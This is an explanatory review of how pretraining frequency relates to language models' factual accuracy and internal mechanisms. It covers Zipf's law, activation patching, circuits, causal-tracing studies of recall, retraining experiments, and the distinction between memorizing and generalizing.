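# Pretraining frequency and whether language models look up or compute their answers

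## Background: training text, model components and circuits

Pretraining frequency is how often a word, name, number or whole fact appears in the text used to train a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some appear millions of times and others only a handful, and these counts predict fairly well which questions a model will answer correctly. It is less clear whether frequency also affects how the model produces its answers, which could come from an association stored for one particular question, a crude cue, or a computation that works for many questions.

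Web text often mentions France together with its capital, Paris, but rarely mentions a star together with its constellation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted an average of about 21 joint appearances per star and constellation pair in the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With five solved examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time. Merullo and colleagues then fitted a single linear map from subject to answer for each relation, and tested whether they could use it to switch the model's answer to a different one. The switch worked in over 90% of cases on average where pairs appeared together at least about a thousand times, but in 44% of cases for stars. This hints at two routes to a correct answer but doesn't prove that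 they exist. Merullo and colleagues leave open how OLMo-7B recalls the stars' constellations, and they don't claim that frequency plays a causal role, because testing that would require retraining whole models on altered text.

### Next-token training and Zipf's law

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "Needle" into two, "Need" and "le". At every position in the text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure computes a penalty, −log p(next token | all tokens so far), which is small if the model gave the actual next token a high probability. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty.

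This procedure does not distinguish facts from turns of phrase. An item enters the average once for each time it occurs, although each repetition counts for less once the model predicts the item well.

The imbalance is large because word counts in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law: frequency = C / rank, where C is a constant for the text and the most common word has rank 1. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, so the law predicts 34,986 occurrences for the second word and 23,324 for the third. The actual counts are higher, at 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and". In a text that followed the law exactly, with 100,000 distinct words and a million occurrences of the most common one, the thousandth word would occur 1,000 times and the last one ten times. The 100 most common words would make up 43% of the text, and the rarer half of the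 vocabulary less than 6%. The most common 0.3% of distinct words would make up 52% of the text. Real English is similar. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that 0.3% of distinct words account for half of all the words in running text.

Researchers still dispute why languages behave like this. Zipf thought the distribution is a compromise between speakers and hearers, who both try to save effort. Random typing would also produce something close to the law, because short strings are both few and probable, so some linguists doubt that we can learn much about language from it. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) derives the law from two facts combined. Word classes differ greatly in size (English has few articles and very many nouns), and a word must be specific enough to distinguish things yet general enough to reuse. In Lestrade's simulations, neither fact produced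 the distribution alone.

Names, like words, vary widely in how often they appear in training text. In the Pile, the training text of the open model GPT-J, "Australia" occurs 3,582,602 times by the counts that Merullo and colleagues used, "Boötes" 2,817 times, and "Caroline Bright", the name of the actor Will Smith's mother, 48 times. These counts are for single terms, and how often two terms appear together is a separate measure. Researchers can obtain either kind of count only where developers have published the training text, as they have for GPT-J, OLMo and the Pythia models. Most of the evidence linking frequency to what happens inside a model therefore comes from these models, which are small by the standards of 2026.

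### Inside a transformer

The models in question are all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and 28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds to the vector and replaces nothing:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of the MLP block. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its output back, so a component in layer 5 can affect one in layer 20 directly.

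Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In one influential interpretation, the block acts as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern (the key) and the second outputs whatever training has associated with that pattern (the value).

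After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. If z_j is the logit of token j, the token's probability is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 2.3 higher than the logit for "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about ten times the probability of "Rome".

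### Activation patching and causal tracing

A component may be active while a model answers and still contribute nothing to the answer. To test whether the output depends on it, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an internal signal (an activation) with the one from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on each prompt and saves the activations. In a third, patched run, the researcher gives the model one of the prompts again, replaces a chosen activation with its counterpart from the other prompt's run, and lets everything downstream compute as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", or the reverse, that activation carries information that differs between the two prompts.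 Repeating this across layers and token positions maps where the model carries that information.

The map shows only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would find where the model represents the language of the text, and it might miss the components that deal with landmarks.

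The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show how the two tests can disagree. If component C needs input from both A and B to produce the answer, restoring A alone does not restore the answer, but corrupting either A or B breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting just one has no effect. Real models contain redundancy of this second kind, such as backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the work. In one estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost performance, which made the disabled component look less than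 a third as important as it was. The patching procedure is also not standardized. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

Causal tracing is the version that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the model should answer "Seattle". For the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. They then repeated the noisy run and restored the clean state at a single token and layer. Two differences summarize the outcome:

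- total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)
- indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" for a Space Needle prompt from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. Restoring a state with an indirect effect close to the total effect would be enough to recover the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have since largely replaced noise with paired prompts, partly because the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

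### Circuits and their tests

After patching components one at a time, researchers can ask which components perform a task together. They can draw a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. The best-known example is the circuit in GPT-2 small that continues "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

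Running a circuit alone requires replacing the inputs from omitted connections with activations from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, or zeros. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output then matches the whole model's, including its mistakes. A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task by itself, and necessary if the model fails without it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures sufficiency and necessity by comparing the probability of the target word with its probability in the full model. For a circuit of 11 neurons, the ratio was 0.95 with the circuit alone and 0.2 with the circuit removed. The ideal ratios are 1 and 0, so the 0.2 shows that the rest of the model could still do part of the task.

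A circuit fails to reproduce the model if it performs much worse or much better than the model does. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads retained about 60% of the model's margin on the task, while an enlarged set of 189 heads by itself outperformed the intact model.

Published circuits look good or bad depending on how much one asks of them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict tests. Circuit and model should outscore each other equally often (equivalence). Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the intact model (independence). And the circuit should contain no superfluous edges (minimality). Two circuits that programmers had written into a model by hand passed all three. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained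 transformers, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and the John-and-Mary circuit passed none, although all four did far better than random subgraphs. Yet that same circuit gave the model's own answer on 99% of new prompts when Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

Geng and colleagues found that the usual faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic search methods, counting as better the circuit that more closely reproduced the model's answers on unseen prompts. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They argue that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it, so the score partly measures how well a circuit tolerates the replacements. When they restored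 selected original signals, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. Their own standard for a better circuit also relies on resampling, so it does not show the undisturbed mechanism, but the result is reason enough not to treat small differences in faithfulness as evidence that one circuit is better.

### The standard account of factual recall

Causal tracing produced the first widely accepted account of how a model retrieves a fact. Meng and colleagues applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and then restoring individual hidden states to their original values. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points,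 against 1.6 for attention. When they also froze the MLP blocks at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, so its effect must have passed through the MLP blocks above it. Freezing attention made no such difference. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the analysis on GPT-J, with similar results.

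Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, identified three steps in recall, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: Apple). First, the early layers add related information to the vector at the subject's last token. Close to half of the 50 words ranked highest by this vector appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, and that share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off early MLP blocks. Next, information about the relation reaches the last position in the prompt, and finally attention extracts one attribute of the subject. The researchers found the order of these last two steps by blocking attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words had the largest effect in earlier layers, while blocking attention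 to the subject had the largest effect in later ones, where it lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of cases, an attention update at the last position already had the final answer as its top word, though the same answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's vector.

The two studies disagree on some points. Geva and colleagues place the enrichment in early layers as well as middle ones. They also found that some attention heads hold associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which does not fit a strict division in which MLP blocks store facts and attention copies them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* adds that the layers causal tracing identifies are often not the best ones to edit to change a fact.

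Both studies also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, but a model can be correct without having stored the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 1,209 prompts used in much of this work. They judged that 510 can probably be answered with a shortcut, such as guessing a birthplace from the sound of a name, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for GPT-2 XL to have memorized the answer. In their own data, the peak in the middle MLP blocks was clear for facts the model had probably memorized but absent when it used a shortcut or guessed.

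How often a fact appears in the training text may therefore affect how a model produces it, and may also mislead researchers who study the mechanism. A model may look up what it has often encountered and use a cue or a general procedure for the rest. Researchers who average over famous and obscure subjects can get a result that fits neither group. Those who extract one circuit from common words and another from rare words may mistake a difference between the circuits for a difference in computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that inference holds.

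## Kinds of frequency and how well each predicts accuracy

Whether frequency changes how a model answers depends partly on which frequency a researcher counts. The term frequency of "Pelé", for example, is the number of times that string appears in the training text. But many texts call the footballer Edson Arantes do Nascimento, "the striker", or simply "he". A count per surface form covers one way of referring to him, while a count per entity adds up all of them. Neither measures how often the text connects him with Brazil. For that, researchers use co-occurrence frequency, the number of documents, training sequences or sentences that contain both terms. A wider window catches more statements of the fact, but also more texts in which the two terms appear together for some other reason.

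Type frequency is the number of distinct cases that fit a pattern, regardless of how often each one appears. The ending "-ed" has a high type frequency because thousands of verbs take it, many of them rare. The verb form "went" is very common, but it counts as a single case. The relation "capital of" has one case for each country, however often the text repeats that Paris is the capital of France. Type frequency matters mostly for whether a model learns a general pattern, and studies of factual accuracy seldom measure it.

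Any of these counts can cover the whole training text or only the part a model has been trained on so far. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. A fact that appears 1,000 times in the full text may have appeared only 20 times by an early checkpoint, and the smaller count is the right one for explaining what that checkpoint can do.

### Counting tools and proxies

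Researchers mostly use two tools to search published training text. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") counts the documents that contain a term or a combination of terms, and Infini-gram counts exact sequences of tokens of any length. Both search a finished corpus, so neither easily shows how much of it a model had been trained on at a given checkpoint. Merullo and colleagues wrote a third tool, Batch Search, for their study of OLMo. It goes through the training batches in order and counts a pair whenever both terms fall within one sequence. At the final checkpoint, the batch counts agreed closely with the WIMBD counts, with a slope of 0.94 for batch counts against WIMBD counts. The slope was below 1 because whole-document counts also include pairs that are too far apart to fall within one sequence.

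A more basic weakness of string matching is that names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and a text about the team may call it "the Bills" or "they". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They labelled mentions of entities in English Wikipedia using hyperlinks, a program that decides which entity a name refers to, and another that resolves pronouns and descriptions. They then searched for 1,000 entities and used a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages mentioned them. With their labels, precision stayed above 97% however many passages they retrieved. It fell to 84% with case-sensitive matching on the full name, which resembles infini-gram, and to 27% with case-insensitive matching that included known aliases to catch more mentions.

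A document can mention both entities in a fact without stating the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, checked 300 documents that contained both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. A third held enough information to answer the question, another 27% held some relevant information, and the remaining 40% held nothing useful.

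When the training text is secret, the most common proxy for frequency is the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Mallen, Asai and colleagues chose this measure in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) because it is easy to obtain and requires no access to the training text. But page views measure how often people look up a subject, so they are a poor guide to a little-known fact about a famous person, and they don't take the answer into account. Gottesman and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on their labelled Wikipedia and found that the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. The same held for models trained on broader text.

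Another proxy is a word-frequency score, usually the logarithm of a word's rate per million or per billion words in a mixture of subtitles, news, books and web pages. These scores measure how common a word is in general use, but they don't separate its senses or measure how often two words appear together, and they can be badly off for a model trained on large amounts of code or scientific papers. Counts from another training corpus work better. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across the corpora. Borrowed counts are therefore good enough for sorting facts from rare to common, but not for estimating how many times a particular model was trained on a fact.

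### The first measurements, 2022 and 2023

Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents (those containing both the question's main entity and the answer) for questions in two standard quizzes, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around ten thousand. Counts of the question entity alone or the answer entity alone also correlated with accuracy overall, but they did not predict accuracy among questions with fewer than five relevant documents.

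Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by giving them to human annotators along with the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which rules out badly worded or confusing questions as the reason models do worse on rare facts. The questions could still be harder in other ways, since reading an answer in a text is a different task from remembering it.

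They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large corpus of web pages, and then trained a second one after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, 100 from each range of counts. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did poorly and differed little. The test therefore shows that documents containing both entities matter for common facts, but it provides little evidence about how a model gets a rare fact right. It also can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from the effect of how often each entity is mentioned, because deleting those documents reduces both.

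Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 relations with subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The correlation between the log of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly was roughly 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model they tested and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Making the model larger helped mostly with popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and GPT-3 got 19%.

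The correlation also depended on the relation. It was clear for questions about a film's director, but for questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and popularity made no visible difference. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models guess the country from the sound of the name. If so, frequency stops predicting accuracy when models can use a heuristic instead of recalling the fact, and accuracy that doesn't vary with popularity may be a sign of guessing.

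Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, studied when during training the link between frequency and accuracy appears. They released 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, all trained on the same text in the same order, which let them count how often the relevant entities had appeared up to each checkpoint. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on TriviaQA began to follow these counts after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. They found the same pattern for arithmetic questions and the numbers in them. Smaller models showed almost no such link, mainly because they rarely answered correctly. A model therefore has to reach some level of competence before its accuracy can vary with frequency, and a weak correlation in a small model is not evidence that frequency has no influence on it.

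### Languages, forgetting and alternative names

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages across the checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The link between frequency and accuracy was weak after 10,000 steps and strong by 30,000. At 400,000 steps, the correlation between the log of the co-occurrence count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. This is not comparable to the 0.4 in Mallen and colleagues' work. The probability of a correct answer has to be calculated over a group of facts, and averaging within groups removes most of the noise that lowers a correlation over single questions.

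Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers from frequency alone. For each language they picked the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't:

| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Share of facts predicted correctly | Correct answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
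| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

The kind of wrong prediction differs between languages. In Russian and Arabic, almost all the wrong predictions were for facts below the threshold that the model answered correctly. There were a few hundred of these, and the model was almost always right on facts above the threshold. In English, by contrast, the 18% of predictions that were wrong covered about 215 facts, and only 7 of these were correct answers below the threshold. The other 200 or so were facts that appeared in more than 108 documents but that the model still got wrong.

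Liu and colleagues attribute most of the rare facts that the model got right in other languages to transfer from English. The model's internal vectors for a question about a rare fact were closer to those for the English version when it answered correctly than when it didn't. The correct answers also clustered in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a guess is more likely to be right. If transfer is the main reason, the count in one language understates how much the model has read about the fact. Shared spelling can make the count overstate how much it has read in that language, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in French and English and a search counts text in both.

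Frequent exposure doesn't guarantee that a model keeps a fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had gained or lost since the last test. Gains and losses were more common among frequent facts. The model still forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval (5.2% in total), and it gained some that appeared ten times or fewer (8%).

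How the passages mention the entities may explain part of this. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat larger share of passages that named both entities outright rather than using a pronoun or a description. The difference was largest for facts with over 1,000 passages. The rarest facts showed no difference because nearly all their passages named both entities. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether it is causal by rewriting the mentions and retraining.

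Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's accuracy depends on which name a question uses. For example, Wikipedia redirects "Jack Back" to the article on David Guetta because they are the same person, but Pythia-12B gave Guetta's occupation as DJ and Jack Back's as actor. Nishida and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 such pairs of names and asked 13 models the same question with each name. Using a pseudonym, a birth name or especially initials often changed whether the answer was right, while small changes in spelling or punctuation seldom did. Sometimes a model answered correctly only with the alternative name.

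Accuracy should depend only on the count for the name in the question if a model stores each name separately, and on the total count across all of a person's names if it stores facts about the person. The two counts rise and fall together, so Nishida and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure the link between one count and accuracy after removing what the other explains. For Pythia-12B and standard names, the partial correlation with accuracy was 0.148 for the total count and −0.009 for the name count. For alternative names, both were positive (0.146 for the total and 0.064 for the name). In the largest OLMo 2 model, the name count had the stronger correlation for alternative names (0.114, compared with 0.065 for the total).

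These correlations are small, and they come from the minority of questions for which the researchers found both counts. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the model stores facts in a simple table with one entry per name. What the model learns about Pelé under one name helps it answer questions that use another, but not reliably.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Most of this work treats a wrong answer about a rare fact as a sign that the model never learned it. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that good accuracy on rare facts would take about a quadrillion parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the best current models have stored most of these facts, and that their wrong answers come from failing to recall them.

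They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles and wrote ten questions for each. Two tested encoding, their term for whether the model has stored the fact. In the first, the model received the opening of the original article, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer, and had to continue it. The second used the same passage with its last sentence turned into a question. Four other questions tested recall without the passage. Two of these were different phrasings of a question asking for the entity that comes second in the source text, and two were phrasings of the reverse question, asking for the entity that comes first. For example, a question in one direction would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The remaining four were multiple-choice versions.

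Each model answered every question eight times. The grade g(q) of a question q is the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out those that were too vague to judge. The definitions are then:

- a model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks
- a model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions

Calderon and colleagues switched off thinking (the intermediate text that many models produce before answering) for the encoding tests, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored. They ran the recall questions with and without thinking.

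They then compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the articles. Google's Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. Multiplying these rates gives an overall recall of about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones, a gap of 24 points. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, with recall rates unchanged, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern.

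Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Across the models built for thinking, it led to correct answers on 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and on at most about 20% of those it hadn't encoded. The questions take a single step to answer, so there is little to work out, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

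One reason for caution is that the two definitions are not equally strict. Passing all four tests is much harder than passing one of two, and the stricter requirement exaggerates small differences. Suppose a model passes each test independently with a probability of 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones. It would pass at least one of two tests 99.8% of the time for popular facts and 98.8% for rare ones, but it would pass all four only 85% and 63% of the time. Calderon and colleagues measured almost exactly these last two rates for recall. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest weakening of memory could look like a large, separate failure of recall. The results on thinking are better evidence for a separate failure, although some of the facts that thinking helped the model recall may have missed the criterion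 by a single question.

A model can also pass the encoding test without knowing the fact, since a model that completes a Wikipedia sentence may have memorized the sentence. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that should be hard to guess from the passage, and they define encoding as reproducing a fact in its original context. For the question of lookup and computation, the result suggests that a model can hold an association that works when the input resembles the training text and fails when it doesn't. Rephrasing a question made no significant difference in their tests, but reversing it did, and GPT-5's score fell from 82.9% to 74%. The reversed questions were no harder than the originals in multiple-choice form, however.

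So rare facts are no longer simply absent from the leading models, at least if the facts appear in Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text. They may still be absent from smaller models. Google's open Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Most of the internal evidence on frequency comes from Pythia, GPT-J and OLMo models, which are in this size range or close to it. When one of them gets a rare fact wrong, it may have failed to encode the fact or failed to retrieve it, and measuring accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

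### From correlation to cause

A correlation between counts and accuracy could arise without the counts doing anything. The obvious test is to change the training text and train again, which is expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to avoid the expense by estimating causal effects from existing models. They drew a diagram of which variables they believed to influence which, and used it to decide what to hold constant. If X is the property of the training text under study, Y is the model's prediction, and Z stands for the variables that affect both, the estimate is

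P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

where do(X) means setting X by intervention. In words, they compared cases that were alike in Z and then averaged over all values of Z.

They applied this to 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. Co-occurrence of subject and object had the strongest effect. Being the object that appeared most often with the subject raised a word's chance of being BERT-base's prediction by an estimated 18.5 percentage points. Being the most frequent object for the sentence pattern, whatever the subject, added 12.4 points, and having appeared in that exact sentence added only 3. The test prompts deliberately included sentences for which the object that usually appears with the subject was the wrong answer. For example, given "Paris is not the capital of", a model still filled in "France".

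This is evidence that the models relied on association and took too little account of what was being asked. The estimates hold only if the diagram includes everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. The models are also old and differ in design from those that produce text one token at a time.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training text in *Rewriting History*. They chose facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters first got right at a particular early checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training five times. In one version they replaced every document that contained both the subject and the object of a chosen fact, and in a harsher version, every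 document that mentioned either.

Removing the co-occurrences lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for the relation. Removing all mentions of either entity eliminated the learning. This changed far more of the documents in the stretch, up to 43.7% compared with at most 4.7%, but accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the damage wasn't general. Moving co-occurrences forward from a later stretch made the model learn the facts sooner, though not all of them.

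Co-occurrence is therefore one cause of learning, but not the only one. A model could also learn from a chain of documents that connects the two entities through a third, or from documents that use a different name for one of them. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that the model may have seen the pair in earlier text and nearly learned the fact already. They can't rule this out because their edits covered at most 500 training steps.

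For questions that don't reduce to a pair of names, they used search engines to find the documents to replace. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, replacing the documents that best matched the words of the questions cut the 1-billion model's accuracy on the chosen questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. A search by meaning found documents that were less useful, and replacing them cut accuracy to 59.4%. Both results are well above the 25% that a model would get by always picking the most common answer.

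The co-occurrence count is also limited because it is the same whichever entity comes first. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) examined relations such as sibling and spouse, for which the reversed statement means the same thing. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. The study compared pairs in which one entity's name appeared over 100,000 times in Dolma, the training text of the OLMo series, and the other's much less often, in some cases under 1,000 times. Models recognized the fact more often when the more frequent name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference.

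The two statements share one co-occurrence count, so something else must cause the difference. He and colleagues attribute it to the imbalance between the two term frequencies. But their score measures how often a model answers yes to true statements, so a general tendency to answer yes about famous subjects would produce the same result. The order in which real texts usually mention the two people could also matter. He and colleagues also count each entity by adding up all its known aliases, the method that did worst in Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, although the wide gap between the most extreme groups gives some protection against errors.

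### What else varies with frequency

Frequent and rare words differ in other ways, so even a perfect count would not isolate the effect of frequency. Frequent words tend to be shorter, and tokenizers increase the difference because they build their vocabulary by merging the character sequences that occur most often. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several that the model has to combine before it can retrieve anything about the word. A difference in the early layers between common and rare subjects might therefore come from combining the tokens of the name rather than from how the model stores the fact.

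Similarly, "Bill" and "bill" are different tokens with different counts, but a search that ignores case merges them. In English, capitalization mostly separates names from ordinary words, so if a group of rare tokens contains more names than a group of common tokens, comparing the two groups partly means comparing names with other words.

Topic also varies with frequency. The countries and capitals in Merullo and colleagues' data are far more frequent than the stars and constellations, but they also involve a different relation, with different possible answers and different kinds of source text. Mallen and colleagues' results show how much the relation alone can affect accuracy. Comparing common and rare subjects within one relation removes some of these differences, and comparing names with the same number of tokens removes a few more.

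Retraining a model on edited text comes closest to changing frequency alone, because the fact, its wording and its tokens stay the same. But a document that mentions France and Paris is usually about other things too, so removing it also lowers the counts of its other words and shifts the mix of subjects. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that these side effects grow as researchers replace more documents.

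## What counts as memorizing and what counts as generalizing

Even a researcher who could change only the frequency of a fact would still have to decide what change to look for in the model. Researchers usually look for a shift between memorizing and generalizing, but people use both words for several different things. For example, a model that repeats a software licence word for word has memorized the text. A model that can name France's capital in reply to any question about it has also memorized something, but it can use that fact in a new sentence.

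### Four ways to reach an answer

It helps to separate four cases:

- In verbatim recitation, the model continues a passage of its training text word for word, and what it has stored works only from that wording.
- In lookup, it retrieves an answer stored for one particular input, whatever the wording of the question.
- With a heuristic, it follows a cue that often gives the right answer without the fact or calculation that the question asks for.
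- With a rule, it handles many inputs in the same way, including inputs it has never seen, and it uses the information that determines the answer.

Heuristics also work on many inputs, including new ones, but they fail differently from rules. A heuristic fails wherever its cue does not match the right answer.

A model could produce "Paris is the capital of France" by recitation, lookup or a heuristic. It is reciting if it completes this sentence but fails on every other wording, and looking the fact up if it answers in any wording. It might also use the heuristic of naming the city that texts mention most often with the country, which could produce Sydney for Australia. No rule can derive Paris from France, because nothing else about the country determines its capital. The model therefore has to store each pair, and can share only the retrieval mechanism across countries.

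A model could answer 7 times 8 from a stored table or by calculating, and the output "56" is the same either way. Writing the question in words or swapping the two numbers shows whether the stored knowledge depends on the wording, but it doesn't distinguish a table from a calculation. Testing larger numbers doesn't either, since a model could look up 7 times 8 and calculate 7,041 times 8. A better test is to disable part of the model. If only 7 times 8 goes wrong, that part held one entry. If many products go wrong together, they all relied on that part.

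A model that gives Sweden as a person's birthplace because their name sounds Swedish is using a heuristic, even if the person was born there. It will give the same answer for someone from Minnesota with a Swedish-sounding name, and for a Swedish-sounding name the researcher invented.

A table of digit sums is the hardest case to classify. In school addition, a child who adds 8,327 and 1,548 starts with 7 + 8 = 15, writes down 5 and carries 1. A table of the 100 sums of two digits, together with carrying, is enough for all 100 million additions of two numbers between 0 and 9,999. The procedure is a general rule in which each step is a lookup. Whether it counts as memorizing or generalizing therefore depends on whether the input is the pair of digits or the pair of numbers, and a description of an addition circuit has to specify which.

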